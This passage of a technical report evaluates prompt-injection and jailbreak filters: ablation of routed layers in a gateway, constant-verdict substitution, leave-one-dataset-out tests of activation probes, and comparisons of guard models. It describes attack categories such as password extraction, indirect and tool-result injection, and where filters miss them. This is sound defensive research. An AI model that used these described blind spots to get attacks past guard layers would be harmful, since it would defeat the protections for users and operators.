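The two constant verdicts change 12 and 140 decisions, with no overlap, so the classifier's answers decide at most 152 of the 25,000 cases, all of them attacks. The constant "malicious" verdict does slightly better than the classifier, because it stops 12 attacks that the classifier let through and blocks no additional harmless prompts. An ordinary ablation table would show only the deletion result, and a reader would credit the classifier with 673 catches.

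### Three meanings of "off"

Most of the 673 lost catches come from a change in the rules that apply to the doubtful inputs. When BARBICAN's switch turns arbitration off, all 7,453 inputs leave review, so the rule that blocks unresolved reviews no longer covers them. A later enforcement step blocks 6,767 of them again, and 686 get through. With a constant "benign" verdict, the inputs stay in review, and the gateway blocks 7,301 and releases 152. Both released totals include 12 attacks that the normal run also releases, so the table shows 674 and 140 changes.

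Other developers might reasonably build the switch differently. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş get 674, 135 or 12 changed decisions depending on what "off" means. Blocking every input that the layer would have received changes 12 decisions, because the normal run releases only 12 of those inputs. The 135 figure is close to the 140 for the constant "benign" verdict, as expected if the inputs stay in review without a verdict. The same ablation could therefore show a loss of 673 catches or a gain of 12.

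The result also depends on how the evaluator counts inputs released on weak evidence. BARBICAN gives them a separate status, "allow limited", but carries out the requests without restriction, so the table counts them as allowed. If a deployment blocked them instead, deleting the layer with BARBICAN's switch would change no decisions, and replacing its verdict with a constant "benign" would change 12.

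### How much a verdict can change

The two constant runs also show the limit on what any classifier could achieve in this position. Let B be the set of inputs that reach the layer, and let R be the inputs in B that the stack blocks if the verdict is "malicious" and releases if it is "benign". The stack blocks every other input in B regardless of the verdict, so two classifiers can lead to different decisions only on inputs in R.

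Compare a classifier with the constant "malicious" verdict, which blocks everything in R. Each harmless input that the classifier releases adds a correct decision, and each attack that it releases adds a wrong one. If it releases h harmless inputs and a attacks, then

net gain over the constant = h − a ≤ number of harmless inputs in R

In BARBICAN, R contains 152 inputs and none is harmless, so h is always zero. The best possible classifier would release nothing, as the constant does.

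A developer who knows only the class balance of the layer's inputs can still calculate a looser limit. If p is the share of attacks in B and |B| is the size of B, the gain can't exceed the number of harmless inputs, (1 − p)|B|. Attacks made up 96.82% of the 7,453 inputs, which leaves 237 harmless ones. The rules after arbitration lower the limit from 237 to zero. When the researchers forced every verdict to "benign", a single condition of the release gate rejected 7,441 of the 7,453 inputs.

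The limit applies only to gains. A classifier that releases many attacks from R can still do serious damage, and R can grow when another layer changes. In a further run, the researchers put PromptGuard 2 in the semantic layer and then added it to the arbitration layer. The second step changed 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse, because the new semantic scores opened the release gate 735 times.

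The argument also assumes that a verdict on one input has no effect on later ones. BARBICAN breaks this assumption by lowering both thresholds once it has stopped more than 62.5% of a user's requests. This rule was inactive in the normal run and changed at most one decision in the arbitration experiments.

### Better classifiers in the same place

The classifier's fault came from its tokenizer, the software that splits text into word pieces. A setting meant for a different family of models inserted "unknown" markers between words, so a text of 29 pieces grew to 51. On all 25,000 prompts, including those that never reach the classifier in normal use, its AUC was 0.392, which is worse than chance. Fixing the tokenizer raised the AUC to 0.855. On the prompts that do reach the classifier, the AUC rose from about 0.37 to 0.79.

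Although the repair greatly improved the classifier, the gateway's recall fell by a third of a percentage point. The repaired classifier labeled 2,747 inputs benign, up from 1,342, and 93.3% of those 2,747 labels were wrong. Almost any classifier would be wrong about most of the inputs it labeled benign here, because nearly all of the inputs were attacks. One that correctly labeled 90% of the attacks and 90% of the harmless inputs would still label about 722 attacks and 213 harmless inputs benign. The later rules stopped most of the wrongly cleared attacks, but the number that got through rose from 12 to 53.

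The high share of attacks among prompts that reach arbitration comes from the earlier layers. Among the prompts that never reach it, 30.11% are attacks, so most of the sorting of attacks from benign prompts happens before arbitration, when the earlier layers' scores determine which prompts are sent there.

PromptGuard 2 classifies these inputs much better than the original classifier, with an AUC of 0.916. It correctly labeled 202 of the 237 harmless inputs, but the gateway blocked all 202 anyway. PromptGuard 2 also stopped the 12 attacks that the original classifier had released, but released four others.

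Moving PromptGuard 2 one stage earlier, into the semantic layer, changed 1,015 decisions, 577 for the better and 438 for the worse. Recall rose to 81.31% and the false positive rate fell to 3.69%. The semantic score helps determine which inputs go to review, so improving it can change the final decision.

The arbitration layer is also slow. Replacing it with the constant "malicious" verdict cut the average time per request from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds. On this test set, a developer would do better to drop the classifier and block everything between the thresholds.

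### Routed layers that earn their place

Routing doesn't always make a layer redundant. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of public classifiers in which 47.75% of the inputs reaching the later layer were attacks. Deletion and substitution had effects of similar size there, and the layer was worth keeping. With such an even mix, neither constant answer works well. If the layer's verdict is final, a reasonably accurate classifier beats both always answering "malicious", which is wrong for 52.25% of the inputs, and always answering "benign", which is wrong for 47.75%. In a simple cascade with no rules after the last layer, switching that layer off and allowing its inputs is the same as answering "benign" every time.

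BARBICAN has a step like this, which can block a request that the main layers have allowed if earlier layers raised warning signs. It receives 15,605 requests, of which 22.75% are attacks, and blocks 1,221, of which 93.86% are attacks. Blocking 1,221 of the same requests at random would catch only about 278 attacks, so the step clearly performs much better than chance. Switching it off lets through 1,146 more attacks and removes 75 false positives, a larger effect than deleting the arbitration layer. None of the design documents mentions the step, and anyone who ablated only the four named layers would have credited its catches to other parts of the gateway.

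The group's earlier gateway, CASCADE, looks more like the arbitration layer. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), also by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, examines its decisions on 5,000 prompts. A language model reviewed 32.6% of the requests, taking 2.5 seconds for each. If a referral to a human counts as a detection, the review changed no outcomes, though it turned 1,492 referrals into denials. Attacks made up 92.94% of the requests it reviewed. If only denials count as detections, always answering "malicious" would have differed from the model's verdict on 136 prompts and been right on 70 of them. The review shortens the queue for human reviewers, but a constant verdict would also do that, without the 2.5-second delay.

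Deleting one layer can disable another that depends on it. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for AI agents whose first layer strips hidden characters from incoming text and then searches for known injection phrases. If it finds one, it calls a judge to remove the planted instructions. Deleting the phrase search would also stop the judge from running, so the measured loss would combine the effects of removing both.

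Lin and colleagues use the judge to catch rewordings that the phrase search misses. By default, the judge receives only texts with a matching phrase, so it can't catch rewordings in any other text. An optional mode runs the judge on every input, which costs more but would let a developer remove the phrase search without also disabling the judge. The first layer also affects later ones, because when it marks a text as untrusted, the agent's next action must go to another judge instead of being approved by rules alone.

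Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş analyzed SafeHarness's code but did not run the system end to end, so the size of these effects is unknown. Their evidence on routed layers comes mainly from BARBICAN, which they built themselves, with CASCADE and the simulation as supporting cases. They have not tested a complete routed defence from another group. They published the records of each decision, so others can check the totals, but are withholding the source code until a graduate thesis is finished. The argument for the limit is simple enough to hold in other systems, but it is still unclear how often real cascades have a layer this constrained.

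### Random verdicts and paired tests

Replacing a layer's verdicts with a constant one tests whether the layer needs to distinguish between its inputs, while replacing them with random ones tests whether it does so better than chance. In the random test, the evaluator keeps the same proportion of "malicious" and "benign" verdicts and compares the stack's results over several runs. The calculation for BARBICAN's enforcement step makes this kind of comparison, with 1,146 actual catches against about 278 expected from random verdicts.

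The published counts allow a rough random-verdict test of the arbitration layer, whose verdict decides the outcome for about 150 attacks. The repaired classifier labeled 37% of its inputs benign. Random verdicts in that proportion would release about 56 of those attacks, and the classifier released 53, which is hardly better. PromptGuard 2 labeled 24% benign, and it released only four attacks, compared with about 37 for random verdicts. An evaluator needs to compare a layer with both random and constant verdicts, because PromptGuard 2 easily passes the random-verdict test but does no better than a constant verdict.

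Small differences between two runs may be due to the choice of test prompts. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, extends the example of five changed outcomes in "Removing one layer at a time" to any number of changes in both directions. Call the number of changes for the worse b and the number for the better c, with m as the smaller of the two. If neither version were really better, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

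p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When b and c are equal, p is simply 1.

For the constant "malicious" verdict, b is 0 and c is 12, so p is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, and chance is a poor explanation for the result. For the transplant, b is 4 and c is 12, so p is 0.077, which is only weak evidence that PromptGuard 2 improved the gateway. In CASCADE, the 136 disagreements between the model and the constant split 66 to 70, so p is 0.80. That result is no reason to prefer the model, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate.

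The constant improved 12 decisions, or 0.05% of the test set, so the effect is small despite its low p-value. The significance test also treats the prompts as independent, but many are near-copies of one another. Grouping the near-copies reduces the 25,000 prompts to 21,807 groups, so the published p-values are somewhat too low.

A developer can automate these comparisons to run whenever the filter changes. The check would run the stack normally, then with each layer's verdicts replaced by each constant verdict and by random ones. It would use McNemar's test to compare the normal run with each replacement run, and flag any layer that doesn't outperform all its replacements. Testing only whether the replacements change the filter's decisions isn't enough. The constant "benign" verdict changes 140 of BARBICAN's decisions, with a very small p-value, yet the layer still performs worse than the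 constant "malicious" verdict.

Such a check would have flagged the arbitration layer while the tokenizer was still broken, a problem that didn't show in the gateway's overall accuracy and recall. But it would also have flagged the repaired layer, because it detects that a layer isn't contributing without identifying the cause. A damaged classifier that received a more even mix of inputs might still beat every replacement and pass. Comparing the tokenizers used in training and in operation on a fixed set of texts would have found this fault.

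The check also can't show whether a layer detects attacks or just features of the test set. BARBICAN has five handwritten rules that together add 937 catches and only 18 false positives, but four of them never fire on the public collections. Those four match formatting that the project's text generator adds to conversations and tool results, so they mostly detect prompts from that generator. The rules predate the test set, so nobody fitted them to its individual prompts, but their contribution probably wouldn't carry over to text from elsewhere.

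A layer that has memorized leaked test data would pass in the same way, because it easily beats a constant. At one point BARBICAN's memory of known attacks included 413 entries copied from the test prompts, and recall in an intermediate test was 86.89%. The developers removed the entries after an audit for copied text, before the run described here.

Substitution can have side effects in a live system. The researchers made BARBICAN's enforcement step block every request. Because the test sends all its prompts as a single user, the blocks soon activated the rule that lowers the thresholds for users with many blocked requests. The arbitration layer's input doubled to 14,944 prompts, and 13,934 decisions changed. A live run includes everything the step's output affects, while a calculation from stored records isolates the step.

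### What developers should report

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ask developers who publish an ablation of a routed layer to report the class balance of the inputs that reach it, because that balance limits what the layer can add. They also ask for a substitution result alongside every deletion result. Developers should also state how the system treats undecided inputs, including what happens to them when the layer is off and which outcomes count as blocks.

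These requests are easy to meet. The class balance is a count from records that most systems already keep, and a substitution takes one more run for each constant. Neither appears in the 19 defences surveyed in "Removing one layer at a time", which makes many published figures hard to interpret. For BARBICAN, the class balance alone gives a limit of 237 additional correct decisions, and only the substitution runs show that the real limit is zero.

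### The same gateway on independent data

All these figures come from BARBICAN's own test set, which is easy to sort without understanding the prompts. A trivial model given only the first word of each prompt labels 96.7% correctly. The labels are also unreliable for prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection that records separately whether a prompt is harmful and whether it is phrased like a jailbreak. BARBICAN's test set counts the plain prompts as harmless and the jailbreak-style prompts as attacks, but 495 of the 1,000 plain prompts ask for something harmful, and 468 of the 1,000 jailbreak-style prompts don't.

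The researchers therefore assembled a check set of 3,003 records from the original public collections, none of them in the first test set. The main comparison uses 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless inputs. BARBICAN catches 31.2% of these attacks, compared with 80.67% on its own test set, and has a false positive rate of 18.0%. PromptGuard 2 alone catches 78.2% of the same attacks, with a false positive rate of 16.9%.

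Much of the drop comes from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in documents. BARBICAN's own test set places the BIPIA attacks in long, generated web pages, and the gateway blocks 99.59% of them. The check set uses the benchmark's original emails, tables and pieces of code, and each appears once with an attack and once without. BARBICAN flags 34.3% of the documents with an attack and 28.8% of those without. PromptGuard 2 does only moderately better, flagging 56.3% of the documents with an attack and 36.0% of those without.

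The arbitration layer also receives a very different mix of inputs on the check set. It gets 323 of the 2,003 main inputs, and only 43.65% of them are attacks. That leaves 182 harmless inputs that a good classifier could rescue. PromptGuard 2, transplanted into the layer, correctly labels 114 of them benign, but the gateway still blocks all 114, and the transplant changes no decisions. The strict release rules are therefore enough to limit the layer on the check set, whereas on the original test set a shortage of harmless inputs limited it too.

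Putting PromptGuard 2 in the semantic layer raises the gateway's recall on the check set from 31.2% to 45.4%. The gateway still catches far fewer attacks than PromptGuard 2 does alone, at almost the same false positive rate.

New data can also change the value of a layer in a stack without routing. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran NeMo Guardrails, an open-source filter, on the check set and on a sample of 3,000 prompts from BARBICAN's test set. One of the filter's checks flags text that is long relative to its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. On the sample, this check caught 116 of 118 BIPIA attacks, flagged no harmless prompts, and caught 180 attacks that every other layer missed. On the check set, it flagged 24.1% of the harmless inputs. BARBICAN's test set had no harmless documents like the web pages that carried its BIPIA attacks, so a check that reacted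 to the pages themselves appeared to detect the attacks.

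## Holding out whole datasets

A trained classifier can learn to recognize the source of its data instead of signs of an attack, much as the NeMo check reacted to web pages. A random split won't expose this, because the test data contain the same clues.

This can easily happen with Mosscap, a public collection of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Fomin uses about 10,000 of these attempts, all malicious and all with the same system prompt, which gives the assistant a password and tells it never to reveal it. A classifier could get every Mosscap case right by flagging any input that contains that system prompt and ignoring the user's message, but it would also flag a harmless question to the same assistant.

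Large collections often combine prompts from many sources. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues (2025) compiled for *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. If a source supplies mostly one class, anything that reveals the source, such as formatting or a stock phrase, helps predict the class. JailbreakDB labels each prompt with its source, so evaluators can hold out a source, although the label sometimes names an attack method or a larger collection instead of the original dataset.

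### Training on every dataset but one

A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test is a leave-one-domain-out test in which the domains are datasets instead of image styles. The evaluator first merges any datasets that share a template, as Fomin did with Mosscap and Gandalf, a set of 114 password attacks with the same system prompt. The evaluator then holds out one dataset, trains a classifier on the rest, tests it on the held-out dataset, and repeats this with a new classifier for each dataset.

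If D₁ to D_K are the datasets and f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all of them except Dᵢ, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where M is a measure such as accuracy. The test requires K classifiers for K datasets. That took Fomin minutes per classifier with simple probes, but it could be too expensive for a large guard model.

Researchers can save compute by choosing one fixed split, which needs only one training run per classifier. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three public datasets and tests on three fixed sets from other sources. One of the test sets combines injection attacks with harmless prompts designed to look like attacks. The result of a fixed split depends on which sources the researchers use for training and which for testing.

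Holding out a whole attack category estimates performance on an unfamiliar kind of attack. This is usually a harder test than LODO, where the held-out dataset is new but often contains a familiar kind of attack. For example, when LODO holds out HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the training data still include AdvBench, another set of the same type. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two sets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The drop was at most one point for jailbreaks and for indirect injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of email injections, rose by 9.9 points when the other indirect injections were also left out of training.

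### Probes on four models

Fomin's benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. After the Gandalf merger, six datasets contain only malicious samples, five contain only harmless ones and six contain both. The main classifier is a linear probe that uses a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

Fomin compared LODO with five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the samples into five parts and tests on each part once after training on the other four. The AUCs below pool the scores from all the test parts.

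| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scores a random harmless sample above a random malicious one 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. The four models perform almost equally well under cross-validation, but the two Qwen models do much worse than the others on new datasets.

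Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one with and without its own training data. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
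| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and the deepset test set has only 116 samples, so the smallest drops could be noise, but the large ones matter. About half of the jayavibhav samples are malicious, so 69.1% is not far above guessing. Enron consists of harmless business emails, so its drop means the false positive rate rises from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that relied on the cross-validated score could end up with a filter that blocks about one harmless email in six.

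Results also vary widely within a category. With each dataset held out in turn, the probe catches 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Using activations from a slightly later position raises the HarmBench figure to 65.0% but lowers the LLMail figure from 71.4% to 29.1%. For InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the results of an agent's tools, recall is 98.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B. A larger model doesn't reliably help. Two probes that use activations from different parts of Llama-3.3-70B catch 28.7% and 64.8% of InjecAgent.

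New datasets can also require different thresholds. The best threshold ranges from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets, so a threshold tuned on familiar data could be far from the best one for a new dataset, even if the probe ranks that dataset's inputs well.

### Do the probes recognize the sources?

Probes can rely on clues about which dataset a sample came from only if the activations contain that information. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore use the dataset as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that probes do so.

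To look for shortcuts in the probe, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers called features. For Llama-3.1-8B the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at any one word piece. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognizable pattern, such as role-play. A linear probe trained on the features gives each one a weight, and Fomin's retention score measures how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing from the training data:

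rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j when the probe is trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and keeps roughly that weight in every run except the one without Mosscap, where it drops to 0.3. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

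Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14%, and 0.7 gives 56%. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts barely distinguish malicious from harmless samples. The other six are active much more often on malicious samples, so they look like good attack detectors until the dataset they depend on is left out. One of them keeps only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset is left out.

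A feature can have low retention even if it detects real attacks. Nearly all the password extraction attempts in the benchmark come from Mosscap, so a feature that correctly detected them would lose most of its weight without Mosscap because few examples would remain in the training data. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcut features on Llama, and the retention score can't distinguish those that respond to the attack from those that respond to the shared system prompt.

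When Fomin then removed all 14 shortcut features, the average AUC on the mixed datasets under LODO fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Scores on individual datasets changed more, with deepset rising 2.8 points and jayavibhav falling 2.4. Fomin attributes the result to other features carrying the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Removing the 14 features is an ablation inside a single layer, and it has the same weakness as removing one of two overlapping layers. AUC may have changed little because the features matter very little, or because they do a lot of harm but other features do the same harm once they are removed. Rerunning the dataset classifier without the 14 features would help distinguish these explanations, because if it could still identify the source, the removal left most of the source information in place.

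Another of Fomin's experiments removes more information at once. It finds the 16 directions in the activations (weighted combinations of the numbers) that best distinguish the datasets, and deletes them before training the probe. Overall results on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed them by only 0.02. The drop suggests that the directions carried more than misleading clues, since removing only those should have improved the results. The effect varied by dataset, with results rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

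Fomin concludes that information about the source partly overlaps with information about whether an input is an attack. Some overlap is unavoidable in this benchmark because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so any direction that separates malicious samples from harmless ones also helps to separate datasets. Deleting that direction removes some of the information a good probe uses. Repeating the experiment on only the datasets that contain both classes would give a clearer answer.

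### Seven attempted remedies

Deleting those directions was one of seven attempts to close the gap, all based on standard methods for making models generalize. Fomin tested six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best distinguish datasets | −1.75 |
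| Weight samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give the attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless samples | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes close to closing a gap of eight points or more. The first also gave unstable results, gaining 13 points on BIPIA and losing 9 on Mosscap. Fomin did not try every possible setting, so a better version of one of these methods might still work. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got a similar result with images.

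The retention score may still be useful for explaining individual decisions. Multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention moves unstable features down the list of reasons for a flag. In Fomin's test, this changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 samples. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new lists more helpful.

### A pipeline with new sources

Fomin's results are for single classifiers. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, held out sources from both single classifiers and a routed cascade. They asked whether classifiers that run on ordinary processors could replace larger models that need graphics processors. They estimated that a million requests cost $2.77 with LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and $13.54 with a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

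They pooled 43,523 different prompts from nine public sources of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and tested under three conditions. The mixed condition splits all the prompts at random. The held-out condition trains on four sources and tests on the other five. The obfuscated condition alters the mixed prompts by replacing letters with digits, adding misspellings and inserting invisible characters. The table shows recall.

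| Classifier | Mixed | Held-out sources | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words | 95.5% | 27.0% | 91.2% |
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 26.0% | 94.2% |
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% | 94.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5% | 47.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| Mamba-130M | 95.6% | 97.5% | 94.2% |

The classifiers in the first three rows run on ordinary processors and rely mainly on how often words or short character sequences occur. They do as well as the larger models on familiar sources but miss most attacks from new ones. Majhi and colleagues explain that these classifiers give almost no weight to words absent from the training data.

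Mamba, a small language model with a different architecture, seems to be the exception. But the held-out test set has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, and Mamba wrongly flags 42 of those 100. The main measure in the study, F1, hides this. If TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of harmless prompts flagged, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Flagging every prompt in this test set gives an F1 of 0.985, slightly above Mamba's 0.981. PromptGuard-86M, a guard model from Meta, scores 0.984 and flags all 100 harmless prompts.

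Mamba may also have trained on the five held-out sources. Majhi and colleagues describe a single trained version, which they use in all three conditions, and don't say that its training data excluded those sources. Training on them raises scores substantially. Gemma's F1 on the held-out test is 0.795 when it trains only on the other four sources and 0.997 when it trains on the mix of all nine. DeBERTa's rises from 0.645 to 0.969. The mix probably includes many of the test prompts, so part of the increase could be memorization.

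The choice of training data could also explain a contradiction in the study's results for LightGBM. In the main results, it has an F1 of 0.412 on held-out sources and 0.948 on obfuscated text. In an appendix, the figures are 0.991 and 0.346. The main results appear to come from separate versions of LightGBM trained for each condition, and the appendix results from one version trained on the mixed data. If so, LightGBM does well on obfuscated text only after training on it, and the study's claim that it beats Gemma on that text by 26 points may rest on an unfair comparison.

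The held-out test is partly a test on a new category of prompt, as well as on new sources. Fomin classes two of the five test sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, as plain harmful requests, while the training sources consist largely of jailbreaks. This difference may be why the drops are so much larger than most of Fomin's.

The study's cascade, GuardChain, has three layers. Rules run first, then LightGBM, and Mamba receives only the prompts that LightGBM scores between 0.35 and 0.65. These are the F1 scores for different versions:

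| Layers | Mixed | Held-out sources | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Rules and LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.435 | 0.942 |
| Rules, LightGBM and Mamba | 0.911 | 0.573 | 0.942 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |

Adding Mamba to the other two layers raises F1 by 0.002 on mixed data and by 0.138 on held-out sources. A developer who ran this ablation only on a random split would conclude that Mamba adds nothing and remove it. Adding the rules lowers F1 by 0.059 on mixed data, most likely because they block harmless prompts that LightGBM would have allowed. On the held-out sources, they catch one attack and block no harmless prompts.

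Mamba receives 1.9% of the mixed prompts and 20.3% of the held-out ones, but the full cascade still stops only 1,286 of the 3,196 held-out attacks. LightGBM catches 888 and Mamba 397. Most of the attacks that get through never reach Mamba, because LightGBM scores them below 0.35. Majhi and colleagues count 2,307 of these confident misses, or 72.2% of the attacks. That figure is too high because it covers every attack LightGBM missed, including the 397 that Mamba then caught. The correct number is at most 1,910, or 60%.

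On new data, a first layer can lose both its accuracy and its ability to recognize doubtful inputs. Widening the band of scores that go to Mamba raises F1 on held-out sources from 0.478, with a band of 0.45 to 0.55, to 0.573. On mixed data, the narrower band gives almost the same F1 and a slightly shorter average delay, so a developer tuning the cascade on familiar data would probably choose it.

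### How far to trust a LODO score

Accuracy is the recall on an entirely malicious dataset and one minus the false positive rate on an entirely harmless one, and AUC can't be computed on either alone. Average accuracy across datasets depends heavily on which ones the evaluator includes. Fomin's probe has at least 98% accuracy on two collections of ordinary instructions, dolly and openorca, under both cross-validation and LODO. Adding more datasets like these would shrink the average gap between the two methods without improving the filter. The gap also appears on datasets that contain both classes. It is 12.5 points of accuracy on five of them, excluding BIPIA because 95% of it is malicious.

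Another weakness of Fomin's overall AUC is that it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. Leaving out an entirely malicious dataset lowers the share of malicious samples in the training data, and many classifiers then give lower scores to everything, so the malicious test samples score lower than they should. Leaving out a harmless dataset has the opposite effect. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) demonstrated this on random data, where a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. Leaving out one sample at a time and pooling the scores gave logistic regression, which Fomin's probes use, an average AUC of 0.23.

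The class balance shifts far more when a whole dataset is held out. About 47% of all samples in Fomin's benchmark are malicious, but the share in the training data falls to about 41% without Mosscap and rises to about 52% without Enron. This could make the LODO result look worse than it should. Fomin's cross-validation doesn't have this problem, because every part has the same balance. But Fomin's training procedure gives the two classes equal total weight, which should offset most of the shift. Austin and colleagues recommend removing extra training samples from the class opposite to the held-out one, so that every training set has the same balance.

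Calculating an AUC for each held-out dataset and averaging the results avoids the problem, since it never compares scores from different classifiers. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling "very risky" for this reason, but notes that an average can't include a test set with only one class. Six datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain both classes, and the probe's AUC on them ranges from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on safeguard. Pooling may exaggerate the 8.4-point gap somewhat, but it can't explain accuracy drops of 16 to 25 points on individual datasets in the table of six, because those are calculated without pooling scores.

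Copies of the same text in several datasets bias the result in the other direction, because the classifier has already seen some of its test data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples have exact copies in another dataset. All of these are harmless, so the false positive rates under LODO are probably a little too low, while recall is unaffected. Majhi and colleagues removed exact duplicates and checked that the training and test data of their mixed split shared no identical text, but this doesn't catch prompts that differ by one word.

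A LODO score also depends on how different the datasets are. If several use the same templates or come from the same research group, holding one out still leaves similar data in the training set, and the score will overestimate how well the filter handles new traffic. The score could underestimate performance if the datasets are stranger than anything real users send. Fomin advises choosing datasets with different kinds of attack and formatting. The spread of results across datasets is probably more useful to a developer than the average, because it shows how badly the filter might do on the next unfamiliar source.

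### Guard models that outsiders can't retrain

LODO works only for someone who can retrain the classifier. A company that buys a finished guard model can't remove a dataset from its training, and often can't find out which datasets the vendor used. A high score on a public benchmark could mean that the model generalizes well or that it was trained on that benchmark.

Fomin's comparison of the probe with finished models has this problem. The probe was tested with LODO, so it never trained on the dataset it was tested on, but the guard models might have. Fomin set the probe's threshold to match each model's false positive rate on the harmless datasets. The third model in the comparison was Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a judge. The table shows the share of attacks each one caught.

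| Attack | PromptGuard 2 | Probe at 0.4% false positives | LlamaGuard | Probe at 3.0% | Llama judge | Probe at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Attacks in tool results | not tested | 24.3% | not tested | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
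| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

PromptGuard 2 catches nearly twice as many indirect injection attacks as the probe at the same false positive rate, although Fomin claims in the study's introduction that the probe leads all three alternatives. The probe does lead the other two, LlamaGuard and the judge. The study doesn't report how PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard perform on attacks in tool results, because neither can process the descriptions of an agent's tools.

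The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions on a smaller set of prompts, and the judge caught between 11.0% and 93.0% of indirect injections. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93.0% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. A single result for a judge is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform with different instructions.

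PromptGuard 2's perfect score on password extraction may mean that the filter recognizes attempts to extract a password, or that it reacts to the system prompt all these samples share. An evaluator could check by sending harmless questions with the same system prompt. Anyone testing a finished filter can also use prompts written after its release, which the vendor can't have used for training.

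## New prompts and changed formats

A company that can't run a leave-one-dataset-out test on a guard model it bought can still write new prompts and compare the model's results on them with its results on public prompts. It can also change one property of existing prompts, such as the format, the wording or the surrounding text.

New prompts resemble future traffic in that the model hasn't seen them before. But they usually differ from the public prompts in several ways, including topic, style, difficulty and the share of harmful cases, and any of these could explain a lower score. In a paired test, the evaluator compares the verdicts on two versions of the same prompt that differ in one property. Both versions have the same topic and difficulty, so a changed verdict must come from that property or from randomness in the model.

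### Public prompts against new ones

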